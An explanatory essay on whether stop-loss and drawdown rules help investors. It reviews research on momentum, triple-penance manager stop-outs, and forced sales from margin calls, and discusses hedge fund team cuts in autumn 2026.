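Many investors use a mechanical rule to cut risk. Under a stop-loss rule, an investor sells an asset after it has lost a set amount and buys it back after some sign of recovery. *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (Kaminski and Lo, 2014) analyses when such a rule raises the expected return.

If each return is independent of the ones before, a rule that exits the asset after losses lowers the expected return by the mean excess return multiplied by the share of time spent out of it. In the running example, with an exposure of 1 when invested, being out 20% of the time lowers the expected return by 1.2 percentage points a year. Growth above cash falls from 4% to 3.2%. A constant exposure of 0.8 would give the same average exposure and growth above cash of 3.5%.

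The rule can help if returns have momentum, meaning that losses tend to follow losses. Kaminski and Lo show that, for reasonable settings, the rule raises the expected return if the correlation between consecutive returns is at least as large as the Sharpe ratio over the same period. The running example's Sharpe ratio is 0.3 a year, or about 0.09 a month, so a monthly correlation of 0.09 would be enough. If prices tend to reverse, the rule does more harm than it would with independent returns.

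Cutting risk after losses can also help if the market switches between good and bad conditions and the rule detects the bad ones. Suppose the asset returns 8% above cash in ordinary years and 12% below cash in bad ones. The rule breaks even if bad years make up 8/(8 + 12) = 40% of the time it spends out of the market. If only 10% of years are bad, the rule has to be much better than chance at identifying them.

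Kaminski and Lo tested the rule on daily prices of US stock futures from January 1993 to November 2011, moving into ten-year Treasury futures after a loss. They tried many combinations of loss thresholds, periods for measuring the loss and conditions for buying back into stocks. Rules that reacted within days mostly lowered the return. Some rules that worked over a month or more did better than holding stocks throughout. In one case, return rose by 1.5 percentage points a year, volatility fell by 5 percentage points and the Sharpe ratio improved by as much as 20%.

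These results are encouraging but weak. The best of many rules will look good partly by luck, and the 19 years included two long market declines in which selling early paid well. The investor also moved into bonds, and Kaminski and Lo found momentum in bonds after long periods of losses in shares. Someone who had moved into cash would have missed that gain.

Varma's *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains* reports less favourable results from nearly three decades of data on dozens of exchange-traded funds. Rules for selling after a given drawdown rarely helped. They often led to a series of small losses, because the investor sold after a fall, missed the recovery and bought back before the next fall. An investor who twice sells after losing 10% and buys back at the old price is down 19%, although the asset is back at its starting price. Varma also found that the rules appeared to help pairs of opposing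 positions, but mostly by limiting losses in periods when nobody would have had a reason to hold them. Varma runs an investment firm and the article summarises his own paper, but the test it describes is broader than one based on a single American index.

A stop-loss rule may reduce risk without raising returns. A trailing stop measures the loss from the highest price since purchase, not from the purchase price as a fixed stop does. A 2025 Advisor Perspectives review of earlier work credits Lei and Li with finding that trailing stops reduce risk better than fixed ones. ACFR's *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk* reports that frequent trading hurts rules with tight thresholds, and that trading costs are highest in the falling markets where the rules sell. With thresholds of 10% to 20%, the rules still significantly reduced downside risk after costs. A smaller constant exposure would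 also have reduced risk, so lower risk alone does not show that the stop was worth using.

### Selling before a recovery

Cutting risk costs the most just before a recovery. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (Alankar, Maymin and colleagues, 2026) compares a fund that kept 70% in American shares and 30% in bonds with one that switched from that mix to 30% shares and 70% bonds on the day the 70/30 portfolio reached its lowest point.

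| Crisis | Drawdown at the switch | Return over the next year without switching | Return after switching | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 40.4% | 50.9% | 25.5% | 25.4 points |
| 2020 | 24.9% | 52.0% | 22.3% | 29.6 points |
| 2022 | 21.4% | 16.3% | 7.5% | 8.8 points |

These costs are close to the worst possible, because the comparison assumes a switch on the lowest day, which is known only in hindsight. An investor who switched earlier would have avoided part of the fall. Alankar and colleagues also work for a firm that sells the kind of strategy they recommend.

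A second comparison in their study does not depend on selling at the exact bottom. Between 2003 and 2026, the 70/30 portfolio grew by 8.9% a year, with a worst one-year drawdown of 38%. A version that switched to 30/70 after a 20% loss and never switched back grew by 5.6% a year, with a worst drawdown of 30%. A cushion rule that sold near the limit but bought back as the portfolio recovered grew by 10.5% a year, with the same worst drawdown of 38%. However, its advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero when they shuffled the order of the returns. The comparison is better evidence against cutting risk permanently than for any particular selling rule.

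An investor might also object that shares are a better buy after a fall. Alankar and colleagues sorted days since 1990 by the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for American shares. Shares returned an annualized average of 10.6% in the month after the calmest fifth of days and 23.4% in the month after the most volatile fifth. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 25.8 percentage points, and the estimated difference shrinks to 1.9 points over a full year.

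Even if the higher return is real, it does not justify keeping the same exposure. Volatility also rose, from 8.3% to 22.4%, so the Sharpe ratio rose only from 0.92 to 0.94. The Kelly bet is the Sharpe ratio divided by the volatility, which gives 11.1 for the calm days and 4.2 for the volatile ones. These one-month averages don't justify borrowing, but the ratio between them is informative. It implies that an investor should cut her exposure by about 60% when markets become very volatile and raise it again as they calm down. An investor who sells because prices have fallen, and waits for them to recover before buying back, may mistime both trades.

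### Stopping a manager

Firms that give money to several managers have to decide how large a loss should end a manager's run. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, give a simple result for independent returns that follow a bell curve. With a mean of m and a volatility of s, the return that a manager has only a 5% chance of falling below after t years, ignoring compounding, is

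m × t − 1.645 × s × √t

If annual returns are independent and normally distributed with positive mean m and standard deviation s, the 5th percentile of cumulative return after t years is mt − 1.645s√t. It falls at first because the fluctuation term, 1.645s√t, initially grows faster than the mean term, mt. It reaches its lowest point after (1.645 × s/2m)² years and returns to zero after four times as long. Recovery therefore takes three times as long as the fall, whatever the Sharpe ratio, a result known as the triple penance rule.

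For the strategy with a mean of 10% and a volatility of 5%, the lowest point is a loss of 1.7% after two months, with a return to zero after eight months. For the running example, the lowest point is a loss of 45% after seven and a half years, with a return to zero after 30 years. A firm that dismissed managers at a loss of 5% would be lenient with the first strategy and far too strict with the second.

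Hedge fund returns are often serially correlated, meaning that a bad month tends to follow a bad month. Bailey and López de Prado conclude that ignoring this can lead investors to underestimate potential losses by as much as 70%. They estimate that some hedge funds may be dismissing more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend to. Serial correlation also shortens the recovery. According to CAIA, an association for analysts of hedge funds and similar investments, an earlier version of their paper found that recovery took as little as 1.6 times as long as the fall, using hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013.

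Replacing managers has a poor record. *Does Past Performance Matter in Investment Manager Selection?* (Cornell, Hsu and Nanigian) found that, using the three-year evaluation periods common among pension funds, investors who chose managers with poor recent results later earned more relative to a benchmark than those who chose recent winners. A CFA Institute summary (2017) of mutual fund research reports little evidence that replacing a manager improved results over the next two years.

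Yan and Riley (2022), in *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows*, find that a mutual fund's worst drawdown reflects its manager's skill and helps predict later returns. Among funds with fairly strong past results, those with small drawdowns later beat their benchmarks by 2.4% a year on average. This is a reason to consider drawdowns when choosing among successful funds, but it does not show that an investor gains by selling a fund just after a drawdown.

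Most of these studies cover funds that own shares and move with the market, where the Sharpe ratio is low and a few years of returns are weak evidence of a manager's skill. Landolfi calculates that even a Sharpe ratio of 1, estimated from three years of returns, has a standard error of about 0.7. The case for dismissing managers quickly is stronger at a hedge fund that demands steady returns unrelated to the market, because a real edge should show up sooner there.

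### Voluntary cuts at hedge funds in autumn 2026

Multi-manager hedge funds divide their money among many teams, which trade separately with borrowed money under strict risk limits. Several of them cut losing teams in autumn 2026, after a fall in technology shares.

Walleye Capital lost 5.9% in October, its worst month since March 2020. *Walleye Capital Plans to Return About $2 Billion to Clients* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says the firm parted with its head of equities and a substantial share of its equity teams, and planned to return about $2 billion to clients, which would reduce its hedge fund to about $10 billion. According to *A Hedge Fund Drawdown Is Not a Credit Recalibration* (2026), another firm, Engineers Gate, dismissed most of a team that held about 14% of its positions after the firm lost about 5.5% from the start of October to the 23rd.

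Millennium, one of the largest firms of this kind, also places money with outside managers. Hedgeweek's *Millennium withdraws $1.5bn from external hedge funds following losses* reports that it withdrew more than $1.5 billion, including borrowed money, from two of them. According to Bloomberg, it withdrew more than $1 billion from Troluce Capital Advisors and $500 million from Axebrook Capital.

The learning argument could justify some of these cuts. Suppose a fund expected to earn 10% a year with a volatility of 5%, and thought there was a 5% chance that it had lost its edge. A loss of 5.9% in one month would be 4.7 standard deviations below the mean, and would raise that probability to about 39%. But the loss would also be extremely unlikely for a fund with no edge, at 4.1 standard deviations below the mean. A better explanation is that the fund's volatility was higher than it thought, perhaps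 because many funds held the same technology shares and sold them together. It should then take less risk of that kind, whether or not its managers are skilled.

Walleye's explanation rested on years of results, not one month. *Hedge fund has two smiling new equities PMs* (Butcher, 2026) quotes a letter in which Walleye's chief, Will England, told investors that years of effort to improve the equity business "did not produce the results we expected" and had cost too much relative to the return. The firm kept its volatility and quantitative businesses and continued to place money with outside stock pickers. Within weeks, it also hired two new equity managers. England seems to have lost confidence in particular teams and the way Walleye ran them, not in equity trading as a whole.

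A multi-manager firm can move money from one team to another, so it loses less by wrongly dismissing a team than an investor with only one risky asset loses by wrongly selling it. Van Hemert and colleagues expect drawdown rules to do the least harm in this situation. Whether the autumn cuts were good decisions will depend on how the replacements perform, and a few years of results will not be enough to tell.

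### Forced sales

Millennium chose to withdraw the money, which forced Troluce and Axebrook to cut their positions whether or not they still believed in them. A forced seller learns nothing from the sale and has little control over its timing or price.

Lenders are the most common reason investors have to cut risk after losses. A lender who finances an investment usually requires the borrower's own wealth to stay above some fraction of the holding's value. If it falls below that level, the lender makes a margin call, and the borrower must add cash or sell. Mahmoud and Goldberg point out that a large drawdown can therefore force an investor to liquidate at the bottom of the market.

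Arini is a hedge fund firm that trades corporate debt. According to *A Hedge Fund Drawdown Is Not a Credit Recalibration*, its main fund of roughly $7 billion had lost more than 26% in 2026 by early November. Margin calls from its banks forced it to sell debt with a reported face value of more than $2 billion, even if its managers thought the debt was cheap at those prices.

The higher an investor's exposure, the smaller the fall that brings a margin call. Suppose a lender requires her own wealth to be at least 30% of her holding. At an exposure of 3, a fall of 4.8% brings a margin call. At 2, it takes a fall of 29%, and at 1.5, 52%. An investor who keeps her exposure constant will usually sell before the lender asks her to. If she starts with $100,000 at an exposure of 3 and the asset falls 10%, she has $70,000 left and a holding of $270,000. The lender would make her sell about $37,000,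 but restoring her exposure to 3 means selling $60,000.

The lender may also change the terms, which is more dangerous. If it raises the requirement to 50% after the fall, she can hold only $140,000 and must sell $130,000 at once, almost half of her position. If selling so quickly costs her 5% of the sale price, she loses another $6,500, or 9% of her remaining wealth. This possibility justifies cutting exposure early, or never taking so much, even if an investor's opinion of the asset has not changed.

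Clients can also force a fund manager to sell after losses. Yan and Riley find that mutual funds with larger drawdowns attract less money from investors. A manager whose clients would leave after a 20% loss needs to set her exposure with that limit in mind before the loss occurs, however patient she is herself. Once withdrawals begin, she has to sell to repay clients, often at the same time as other funds facing withdrawals.

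An investor who has not borrowed and does not need the money soon can avoid most forced sales. After a loss, she has time to check whether her estimates have changed enough to justify reducing her exposure. Borrowers and fund managers have to secure that time in advance, for example by borrowing less, arranging loans that the lender cannot recall early, or agreeing with clients on longer notice periods for withdrawals.
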